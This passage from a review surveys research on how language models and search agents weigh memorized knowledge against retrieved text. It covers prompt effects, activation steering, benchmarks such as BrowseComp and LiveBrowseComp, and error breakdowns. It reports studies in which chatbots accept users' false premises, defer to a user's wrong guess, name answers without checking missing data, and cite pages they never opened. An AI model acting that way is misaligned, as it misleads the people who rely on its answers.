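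Fouilhé and colleagues tested fluency more directly by replacing one false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that made the same claim. The probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. But irrelevant changes could have larger effects. When they inserted a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, the share of answers that followed the sentence rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B. In some newer models, the same sort of paragraph lowered that share. Rewording the question could change the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 points. A memorization ratio therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so comparing ratios from two papers is risky unless the prompts match.

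A plausible error should also be harder to reject than a blatant one. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varies how plausible the error is by altering the answers in passages from six domains, including drugs, news and records. It records the size of the change for numbers and uses three levels of increasing distortion for names and locations. Its more than 1,200 questions test both whether a model keeps a right answer when the passage is wrong and whether it gives up a wrong answer when the passage is right. Someone deciding how far a model should defer to its sources needs both figures.

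### When the model's own answer is in play

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier studies disagree because they put models in different situations. The paper, from May 2026, distinguishes three, which it calls regimes:

- **One source.** The model sees a document and a question, and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer. The quality of the document should matter most here.
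- **Competition.** The model's own answer and a contradicting document are both in play. What should matter most is how well the model knows the fact.
- **Assigned source.** The instructions tell the model which source to use, and this should override everything else.

The experiment used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, divided into three groups by how often people visit the relevant Wikipedia page. The contradicting document was a single false sentence, such as one naming John Farrow, who died decades before the series was made, as the director of *Breaking Bad*. In the competition regime, the model's own closed-book answer appeared as its previous turn in the conversation, followed by a message that a new source contradicted it. The last column below comes from a smaller run of 100 questions in which the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because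 the document might contain errors.

| Share of answers that followed the false sentence | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

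The first column shows that a passage can override a model's memory without being long or fluent. One bare sentence was enough, even though the models could answer 40–62% of the questions correctly without it. Like Xie and colleagues' passages, a bare sentence contains no clues to the old answer, such as a mention of the Washington Monument. The absence of such clues may matter more than fluency, but Jeripity Venkata did not vary fluency, so the experiment can't show whether it does.

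It is also doubtful that the models believed the sentence. The prompt was simply a statement followed by a question about it, and a cooperative reader might take that as a request to repeat what the statement says. The last column supports this reading for the three commercial models. With the same sentence still in view, GPT-5.5 followed it only 6.1% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The false sentence hadn't erased the memorized answer. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick followed that instruction much less reliably. (The opposite instruction, to use only the document, took all five models to 100%.)

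In the competition regime, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer less often when the topic was familiar. Claude's rate fell from 95.3% on the least-visited topics to 71.7% on the most-visited ones, and GPT-5.5's fell from 94.6% to 71.0%. The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its table lists that as the rate for obscure ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly varied with familiarity, and a quarter of DeepSeek V3's answers matched neither source.

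The way the prompt presented the model's earlier answer also mattered. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at 98.2% when a single message told it what it had said and then gave the false sentence. The rate fell to 84.0% only when the answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. A search agent that writes down a guess before searching is in a similar situation, although the contradicting text in this test was always false.

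The supplied sentence was always false, so following it never improved an answer. The experiment measures how easily a sentence can override a model's memory, and a rate near 100% suggests that models will accept misinformation as readily as corrections. The questions also asked for the disputed fact directly. High acceptance on them doesn't guarantee the same for larger requests where the fact is only one part, such as the one on which Qwen3.7-Max still named Viktor Orbán.

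Conflicts in real search results are usually less stark. Augenstein reports that they were rare in her group's collection of real claims and web evidence. The models made more use of evidence that closely resembled the query and were less faithful to long documents. A study built on one-sentence contradictions doesn't test the effects of similarity to the query or document length.

### Reading about things the model already knows

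A model's memory can also affect its answers when the text doesn't contradict it. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemoReason*, using the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme. They wrote 12 questions on each, then made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing the names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article reported 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the invented numbers also had to add up.

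The result is two texts that require the same reasoning, only one of which could have been in the model's training data. If a model worked purely from the text, it should do equally well on both. All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest-scoring model, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a 78% increase in errors.

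The gap was wider on questions that needed arithmetic, reasoning about time or other inference, and whose answers changed with the invented details. There every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points, and each loss was statistically significant. (The paper's headline figure of 15.7 points is the worst result for one model on one type of question.)

Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to the fictitious reasoning questions matched the answer from the real article. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that is about six or seven of 325 errors. Models therefore seem to make few of these errors by skipping the reasoning and reciting the famous answer. In the altered war passage, by contrast, the model's wrong answer, "Germany", was the memorized fact.

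The gap may arise because memory supplies some of the right answers to questions about real subjects. A model that misreads a passage about the Apollo programme can still get the date right if it already knows it, but the same misreading of a passage about an invented space programme produces an error. If so, the gap measures how much memory helps with familiar texts, and doesn't show that memory interferes with unfamiliar ones. The study can't rule out other explanations, such as invented names being harder to keep track of.

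When the researchers replaced only some of an article's details, the text again conflicted with the model's memory. Accuracy fell as the share of invented details approached half, then partly recovered as that share approached 100%. A text that mixes familiar names with false facts about them is evidently harder to reason from than one about unknown things. An article on a recent event is somewhat similar, since most of it matches the model's memory but a few crucial details don't.

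More reasoning did not remove the effect. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the gap between real and fictitious articles was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 points at both medium and high, an increase that could be due to chance.

### A direction between memory and text

The experiments so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, looked at what happens inside the model. A model processes text in layers, and after each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. While the model is running, researchers can add another list of the same length, called a direction, to the activations. Adding more or less of a direction is called steering.

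To find a direction for choosing between sources, the team compared two prompts. One was a plain question, such as "What is the capital of France?" The other put a false statement before it, that the capital is Lyon. They used only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, in several phrasings, and wrongly after the false statement. They averaged the activations at the last token for each kind of prompt, at the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions, and subtracted:

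v = average activations for the question alone − average activations with the false statement.

When the model later meets a conflict, its activations h at that layer become

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards its memorized answer, and a negative α pushes it towards the text. With α = 0 nothing changes. The main tests used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on passages with swapped answers of the kind that Longpre and colleagues had introduced:

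| Model | Memorized answers, before and after steering to memory | Passage answers, before and after steering to text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% → 56.8% | 49.4% → 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% → 54.6% | 36.7% → 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% → 80.9% | 52.6% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% → 59.0% | 45.8% → 60.2% |

A direction made from a random split of the examples had almost no effect. The real direction also worked on other factual test sets without being recalculated, though on one of them, CounterFact, it moved Llama's answers only about three points towards memory and one towards the text.

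This result, which comes from intervening inside the model, confirms what the "use your own knowledge" prompts suggested, that a model answering from the passage often still has the memorized answer available. With eight passages supporting the false answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave the memorized answer 17.1% of the time, and steering raised this to 47.9%. When memory and passage conflict, a wrong answer can therefore come from which source the model uses, even when it has memorized the fact and the passage is in its context.

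That doesn't make the direction the mechanism by which a model chooses, because adjusting other internal features also changes the outcome. Earlier methods that do this worked about as well in several cases, and one of them brought Llama-3.1-8B to 58.7% memorized answers, slightly more than the new method. Lou and colleagues describe the direction as a useful control axis and expect that broader circuits take part in the choice. Pushing on the direction also failed to change some answers. After a false statement that the George V Coast is in Africa, the model kept answering "Africa" at every strength shown, although it had the correct answer, Antarctica, in memory.

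The direction may also have less to do with conflict than its name suggests. The researchers computed two more versions, one using passages that agreed with the model and one using irrelevant passages. Both pointed nearly the same way as the original, with cosine similarities of about 0.88 and 0.90 (1 means the same direction), and both had much of the same effect. On one test set, the original raised memorized answers from 15.9% to 86.5%, and the version from irrelevant passages raised them to 74.0%. So a large part of the direction seems to encode whether there is any text to draw on, and a smaller part whether that text contradicts memory.

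Steering also can't determine which source is right. Someone has to choose the sign of α in advance, and pushing the model towards the text helps when the passage is correct and harms when it is false. Even without a conflict, steering lowered accuracy on questions that the models had answered perfectly to between 81% and 98%, depending on the test set and the sign.

Steering a model towards the supplied text helps on more realistic tasks, but the size of the gain varies. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62% to 82% on RGB, a test with deliberately false documents in which the model gets credit for repeating what they say. On CRAG, which supplies web-style passages that can be long, outdated or only partly relevant, it raised the score from 23.7% to 25.8%. Most of the errors on CRAG must have had other causes, such as failing to find the right sentence or to combine several.

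## Do search agents discover answers or confirm what they already believed?

In the conflict experiments, researchers chose the passage and gave it to the model. A search agent has to find its own passages, so its prior answer can affect the result much earlier, through the queries it writes, the pages it opens and when it stops. An agent that already suspects the right person can search for the name, find a page that fits the clues and finish in two steps. It scores the same as an agent that started with no idea and worked out the answer from what it read.

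In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran three tests, centred on BrowseComp's hard web-search questions, to find out whether current agents discover answers or confirm what they already believed. They conclude that agents mostly guess from memory and use the web to confirm the guess, a habit they call intrinsic knowledge dependence.

### Answering a search benchmark without searching

For the first test, Fan and colleagues removed all tools and gave six models the questions from BrowseComp and three other agent benchmarks. Each model had four tries at each question, and a question counted as solved if any of the four was right (pass@4). The 24 scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5%.

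A score of 44.5% is high for questions that are supposed to need a long search, but it doesn't mean that MiniMax M2.5 knew 44.5% of the answers. Models were instructed to make their best guess when unsure, and a model that names a different candidate on each of four tries has four chances to be right. MiniMax M2.5's average accuracy could be anywhere from 11.1%, if it got each solved question right only once in four tries, to 44.5%, if it got them right every time.

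A correct guess may not even come from memory. In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 800 questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, still correctly answered 6.3% of the English questions and 10.3% of the Chinese ones. It must have guessed most of those answers or inferred them from the clues, unless the facts were published early.

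MiniMax M2.5's closed-book score is also suspiciously high. It was about twice the average of the other five open models in Fan and colleagues' second test, although MiniMax M2.5 is the smallest of the six, with 230 billion weights. The model may have seen some of the answers in training. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. Broad knowledge can also produce high closed-book scores without any leak, as Fan and colleagues argue, but their test can't separate the two explanations.

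### Taking the evidence away

The second test used *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of documents. To build it, the team gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, and 830 questions passed. To get distractors, the team had another model break each question into about seven simpler queries and collected what Google returned for them. The collection has about 100,000 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents and 76 distractors per question.

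Fan and colleagues deleted all the evidence documents and left the distractors. Agents could search as usual, but they could no longer retrieve any document that the annotators had marked as supporting the answer. These are the pass@4 scores:

| Model | Closed-book | Search with evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
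| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| **Average** | **26.1%** | **6.2%** |

On average, the models failed at least three quarters of the questions they could solve closed-book. This is strange for agents that depend on their own knowledge, because an agent that trusted its memory would have searched, found nothing useful and given the answer it already had. Its score should have stayed near 26%.

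One explanation, which Fan and colleagues also give, is that the distractors drew agents away from right answers. The distractors match parts of the question, so they can make a wrong candidate look plausible. An agent that abandons a right answer for such a candidate is relying too much on what it retrieved, which is nearly the opposite of relying on memory.

Alternatively, the agents may have declined to answer. The closed-book prompt required a best guess, while the standard instructions for search agents were to avoid unsupported speculation and to answer once they had collected enough information. An agent that followed both sets of instructions would guess without search and hold back with it, so its score would fall even if its beliefs stayed the same.

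In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2026) removed the supporting passages for three sets of multi-step Wikipedia questions. A search agent running on Qwen3.5-Plus then declined to answer 76.7% of the time, gave a wrong answer 12.8% of the time and gave a right one 10.5% of the time. With no retrieval, the model answered about 51% of a larger sample of such questions correctly. The drop in accuracy is about as steep as the one Fan and colleagues found, and most of it consists of refusals, which Zeng and colleagues count as the desired behaviour.

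Some agents may also have failed to finish their searches. EvoBrowseComp allows 40 tool calls per question, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum reasoning setting exceeded that limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At the next lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. An agent looking for documents that no longer exist has even more reason to keep searching. Fan and colleagues don't divide the failures in their test into wrong answers, refusals and unfinished searches, so how much each contributed is unknown. The comparison would have been much more informative if the agents had received the same instruction about guessing in both conditions.

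### Where the queries come from

For the third test, Fan and colleagues put the evidence back and traced the key information in each query to the place where it first appeared. They classed the query as originating with the model if that place was the model's own reasoning, or from retrieval if it was a search result. More than half of every model's queries originated with the model, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

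When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it from 24.7% (GLM-5.1) to 32.2% (DeepSeek v3.2) of the time. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds.

Starting a query from a hypothesis can be reasonable. One BrowseComp question asks for a learning institution that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. A search engine is unlikely to match that description directly, so a human researcher would also think of candidates and check them. The classification can also credit the model with ideas that came from its reading. If an agent reads that a festival took place in a certain town and then searches for colleges there by name, the names come from its reasoning, but the page prompted them.

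The low rate of use doesn't show that agents ignored the answer two thirds of the time, because an evidence document may support just one of several clues. The agent may have settled that clue already, or may not see the document's importance until five rounds later. In Chen and colleagues' setup, the search tool shows only the first 512 tokens of each document. If Fan and colleagues kept that setting, some of the evidence was in text that the agents never saw. Tests that give a model the decisive passage directly avoid these problems.

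Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured the effect of starting from a hypothesis more directly. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that no model could already know the answers. They asked each question twice, once plainly and once with a remark that the user believed the answer was a certain (wrong) name but wasn't sure and wanted the agent to check. The remark lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy by 43.5 percentage points, Qwen3-Next's by 34.0 and MiniMax M2.5's by 21.5. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

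The models that did worse went wrong at different points. GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to retrieve any document that contradicted the user. Qwen3-Next retrieved such documents nearly as often as before but opened them much less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened one but still gave the user's wrong answer in about 45% of those cases.

Correct suggestions from the user generally raised accuracy, so the effect depends on whether the hypothesis is right and whether the agent can drop it. Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, which is closer to the case that worries Fan and colleagues, and the effects were smaller and less consistent. Some of the harm from the user's suggestion may come from deference to the user, which an agent's own guess wouldn't cause.

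An agent that lets the evidence guide its search can also search one-sidedly. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how an early document on one side of a question can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more documents on that side and stop before finding any on the other. Xiao and Yu found a related effect by swapping the order of two search results. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in the nine models where they detected an effect.

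The diagnostics therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one Fan and colleagues draw. Memory supplies many of the leads that agents follow and raises their BrowseComp scores, though pass@4 exaggerates the gain. When a search finds no support, agents seldom fall back on a right answer that they could have given without searching. The second test therefore contradicts the claim that agents favor what they know over what they read, since agents that did so would have kept more of their right answers.

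### Knowing and finding in one score

Even the narrower conclusion is a problem for anyone who uses BrowseComp to measure how well agents search. With c, r and s as before (the closed-book score, the share of wrong answers that search corrects and the share of right ones that it spoils),

accuracy with search = c × (1 − s) + (1 − c) × r.

A search agent's benchmark score combines the answers it already knew with those it found. On BrowseComp with tools, MiniMax M2.5 reached a pass@4 of 73.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 69.8%. Their closed-book scores were 44.5% and 20.4%. If search made none of their right answers wrong, MiniMax found 51% of the answers it lacked and DeepSeek found 62%, which would make DeepSeek the better searcher despite its lower total.

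The mix of remembered and discovered answers also changes over time. Suppose agents always find half of the answers they don't know and never abandon a right answer they already know. If older models know 20% of the answers to a fixed set of questions and newer ones know 40%, the score rises from 60% to 70% with no improvement in searching.

*ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper on this problem. In its example, a model asked which team Kobe Bryant started his NBA career with answers "Los Angeles Lakers" whether or not it has a passage about him, so a right answer doesn't show that it used the passage. To avoid this, the benchmark's questions are about data that models were unlikely to have memorized, such as recent flight records, coffee prices and the diaries of invented people.

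ToolQA used ChatGPT to draft about 50 question templates for each data source, then removed every template that ChatGPT could answer from memory more than half the time. This ruled out questions like "What is the distance between LAX and SFO?" but kept those about whether a particular flight was cancelled on a particular date. On the resulting 1,530 questions, ChatGPT without tools scored 5.6% on the easy ones and 2.0% on the hard ones. The best results with tools, both from ReAct prompts, were 43.1% and 8.2%. Because the scores without tools were so low, most of the score with tools must come from using them.

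How well a filter like this works depends on the model and the number of tries it gets. ToolQA includes 100 maths problems that Zhuang and colleagues chose because ChatGPT had failed them, and ChatGPT then solved 26 of them. *SearchArt* (2026), which produces questions for training search agents, is stricter and keeps a question only if a model without tools fails it on every one of several tries. That removes most questions the model failed only by chance, but a later or larger model may still know the answers to the rest.

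### Questions too recent to remember

Fan and colleagues instead wrote questions about very recent events. Their benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, has 335 questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before they built it. They collected events from six public databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They removed famous events, which models might learn quickly through later training, and facts that were still changing, such as box-office totals.

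Human annotators turned the remaining events into questions. For one question, they started from an eight-minute film released in March 2026 and asked for its title. They gave as clues that one of the two production companies shares its name with a budgeting method from the 1970s and that one person both directed the film and played the lead. The answer must be a short string that doesn't appear in the first three pages of search results for the question.

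Three other people then checked each question in each of several ways, and a fourth compared their findings:

- They visited every cited page to confirm the answer.
- They looked for rival answers, using candidates from four AI models that had each tried the question eight times.
- They searched for older pages that would make the recent ones unnecessary, and dropped the question if they found a full set.
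- They tried to solve it themselves, and dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the average accuracy over four runs was much lower than on BrowseComp:

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
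| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The paper describes the drops as roughly 25 to 40 points, but in its own table they range from 13.8 to 35.8. It also says that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. But the paper calculates a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two columns (1 would mean the same order), and most of the reshuffling comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2. Without it, the correlation among the other ten models is about 0.92.

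Fan and colleagues attribute the falls to the loss of memory, and they have some good evidence. A separate group of people, who had at least two hours per question, solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of LiveBrowseComp questions in similar times, so the new questions aren't harder for humans. The agents finished a large cluster of BrowseComp questions within very few steps, as one would expect if they were confirming a suspicion, and that cluster mostly disappeared on LiveBrowseComp.

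But memorized answers can't explain the whole fall. For five of the six models in the evidence-removal test, the fall is larger than the closed-book score, even though pass@4 makes that score as high as possible. MiniMax M2.5, which has by far the highest closed-book score, fell less than GLM 5.1. Partial knowledge might explain some of the rest, since an agent that recognises one person in a chain of clues has less to search for. Obscure recent facts may also be harder to find, because few pages mention them and search engines have had little time to index those pages.

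*LiveSearchBench* (2025) offers a way to check this because it uses the same automatic method to build an older and a newer set of questions. It compares two snapshots of Wikidata, an open database that stores facts as triples such as (ICLR 2026, country, Brazil), and keeps the triples that are new or have changed. A program turns these into questions at three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions ask for one fact, the middle level combines several conditions, and the hardest level makes a condition vaguer (such as by replacing a football club with "a Saudi Arabian club") and adds another step. A database query confirms that each question has exactly one answer. One batch of 300 questions uses changes from late 2021, which the tested models had probably seen in training, and another uses changes from mid-2025, which they had not.

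Qwen2.5-14B's closed-book accuracy, averaged over the three levels, was 20.9% on the 2021 batch and 7.0% on the 2025 batch. Standard retrieval raised these scores to 52.8% and 26.6%, gains of 31.9 and 19.6 percentage points. The researchers' conclusion that retrieval helps more on new facts is therefore true only relative to the lower starting score. If retrieval turned no right answers wrong, it corrected 40% of the answers the model had missed in the 2021 batch and 21% in the 2025 batch.

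The researchers acknowledge that the 2025 questions may happen to be harder, and that many concern rare or new subjects with little coverage online. The same probably applies to LiveBrowseComp. Using recent questions takes memory out of the score, but it also makes the answers harder to find, so the drop from an older benchmark overstates how much of the older score came from memory.

Models trained since early 2026 may also have learned some of the facts in LiveBrowseComp, which date from that time. Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 9.0% on the English questions in EvoBrowseComp without tools, compared with 46.2% with them. Wang and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every year, first removing any question that most of the leading models can answer closed-book. *LiveNewsBench*, a 2026 benchmark, regularly generates new questions from recent news articles.

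## At which step between question and answer is the evidence lost?

A wrong answer can come from any of the five steps a search agent takes: deciding to search, writing a query, opening the right source, accepting the evidence in it, and stopping to answer. Telling a model to trust its evidence helps only with the fourth step, so how much the instruction could achieve depends on how many errors happen there. Researchers have begun to locate the errors by reading logs of failed searches and by giving the model, partway through a search, the page it missed.

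### Deciding to search

Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Wired blamed the model's training data, which ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disputes that explanation in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Two days after the attack, the center asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so ChatGPT probably searched the second time but not the first.

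One question asked twice shows that the same product can succeed or fail, but it doesn't give a failure rate. According to CJR, chatbot companies use automated routing systems to decide which requests need a search, and they don't disclose how these systems work. Perplexity, whose chatbot also denied the capture, told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

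The wording of a question also affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan separated their questions about fresh news into those with an explicit time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", and those without. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions with a cue and 82% of those without, Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. The researchers made this split after seeing the results, using a crude list of words, but the pattern fits the failures on requests that need a current fact but contain no time cue.

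In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) tested a case where the missing evidence is clearly marked. Each task shows a table of five candidates and asks which one qualifies, if the table establishes exactly one. A field that could change the answer reads "NOT_SUPPLIED". The model is told that this means unknown, not false, and that it must not make assumptions. It is also offered one tool call that would return the missing value.

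Qwen3-32B called the tool in 469 of 512 first responses. In 33 others, it named a winner without checking. In one of these, it reasoned that the missing field could matter, then treated the field as a "no" because it couldn't confirm a "yes".

Bronder restarted all 33 cases from the point where the model had answered and supplied a tool response in three versions that differed by a single character. The model withdrew its answer in all 33 cases when the response undermined it and kept it in all 33 when the response confirmed it. The model also never changed its answer when the response contained no information, so a second chance to think had no effect on the answer without new evidence.

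In a separate experiment with 64 tasks, a program checked whether the visible table supported each of the model's answers and fetched the missing value when it didn't. The program could do this without knowing the correct answer. It fetched a value for 21 answers. Ten of these were wrong, and the model corrected them all. The other eleven had been right by luck, and the model kept them. The number of correct answers rose from 54 to 64.

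These failures occurred because the model didn't call the tool. It accepted the evidence every time the tool returned it, but this was an easy test because the tables were invented, so nothing the model had already learned contradicted them. The failures were also erratic, as they seem to have been with ChatGPT. Of the 31 prompts that led to a failure, 29 did so on only one of two tries. A second model, Gemma 4, called the tool in all 512 of its first responses. Bronder didn't give Gemma any complete tables, so it may have detected that data was missing, or it may call a tool whenever one is available.

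### Finding a page that has the answer

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. A program wrote the questions each day from that day's BBC News reports in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. With search on, the chatbots averaged 88.1% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 95.6%. (In a one-day check, scores fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots had to write the answer instead of choosing it.) With search off, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions dropped by 31 to 46 points.

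The researchers then sorted all 1,497 errors by cause:

| What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| The search found a different source on the topic, with different details | 32.7% |
| The chatbot had the right information but gave an unreadable answer | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overruled the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
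| The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| The chatbot misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The chatbot confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| The chatbot dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Nearly three quarters of the errors happened because the chatbots didn't have the right source. They overruled their evidence 123 times in 12,600 answers, so an instruction that always prevented this would have raised their average accuracy by at most one percentage point. Overruling made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 5.8% to 9.7% for the other chatbots.

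A chatbot can trust the evidence it finds and still be marked wrong because the answer key came from a different source. For example, BBC Hindi, the source for one answer key, reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers. English-language sources put the figure at 10–12%, and chatbots that found those sources answered from them. Some of these "errors" may be defensible answers. The problem was worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79.3%, compared with about 89–91% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language outlet.

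The division between causes is approximate, because three language models assigned the categories and all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The rate of overruling was also low partly because the questions were about events from the same morning, on which a chatbot has little stored information.

A false belief can also come from the user. The researchers altered a detail in some of the US and Canadian questions. One asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, when the report had described the nine victims. Four chatbots that scored 88–96% on the unaltered questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that the chatbots accept the user's version of events and then search for material that fits it.

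Longer searches also fail mostly because they never return the right page. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on all 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus. For each question, human annotators have marked the gold documents, those in the benchmark's collection that are enough to derive the answer. In five of the six agents, 51.6% to 64.1% of errors came from searches that never returned a gold document. On the 366 questions where only some agents found a gold document, those agents were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

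All six agents used the same search engine, but the average share of gold documents they found ranged from 52.0% to 78.7%, so the difference must come from their queries. More searching didn't make up for bad queries, and failed searches went on roughly two to three times as long as successful ones. *LiveBrowseComp* traces most queries to the agent's own ideas, which may be why an agent that starts with a wrong idea has trouble recovering.

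Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 1,243 failed searches by eight models. They attribute only 22.8% of the failures to missing evidence and the rest to how agents handled the evidence they had, such as settling too early on one candidate.

The gap between the two studies may be smaller than it looks. Liang and colleagues kept only failures whose cause an annotator could identify from the log, and a page that an agent never found leaves little trace there. They also labelled the earliest error in each search. If an agent settles on the wrong person and so never looks up the right one, they count a badly handled candidate, while Liu and Zhu count a missing document. In Liang and colleagues' data, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the failures. In many of the others, the agent may not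 have retrieved the right answer at all.

### Opening the page

A document can appear in the search results without the agent reading it. Liu and Zhu count a gold document as found once the search lists it with a snippet, so some of what they call failures to use evidence may be failures to open the document.

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) separated the remaining steps by controlling them one at a time. They asked models BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book and recorded a wrong answer for each. They then asked again with that wrong answer already in the conversation, usually as if the model had just given it, and varied how much of the evidence reached the model. Their search experiments used two small models with publicly downloadable weights, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron 3 Nano. Each search listed results with a title and a 500-character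 preview, and the agent could open any page over up to 20 rounds.

The first change was to list 20 results per search instead of five. Over 100 questions, with the wrong answer in the conversation, the share of gold documents that the agents' searches returned rose by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0), and the agents opened a gold page about as often as before (a change of −1.0 point, interval −7.0 to 5.0). The intervals are consistent with a modest benefit, but the agents evidently left many of the added results unread.

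The researchers then made sure the agent would see the right page by placing a gold page at the top of its first search results. They did this for 25 questions with Qwen3.5 and 26 with Nemotron, both with and without the wrong answer in the conversation. The agents still opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of episodes, compared with 8% to 32% when they searched unaided. Accuracy rose by 22.0 points for Qwen3.5 (interval 6.0 to 38.0) and by 10.0 points for Nemotron (interval −4.1 to 25.0).

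An agent can have good reason to skip the page with the answer. BrowseComp questions chain several clues together, and that page may match only the last of them. It may look irrelevant to an agent on its first search that hasn't worked out the other clues yet. Previews help with this. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) reports that removing a 25-token preview chosen to match the query lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points on three document collections.

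Commercial agents also leave many pages unopened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited in its research reports. Some citations to unopened pages may still be sound, since a search result can contain enough of a page to support a claim.

### Accepting what the page says

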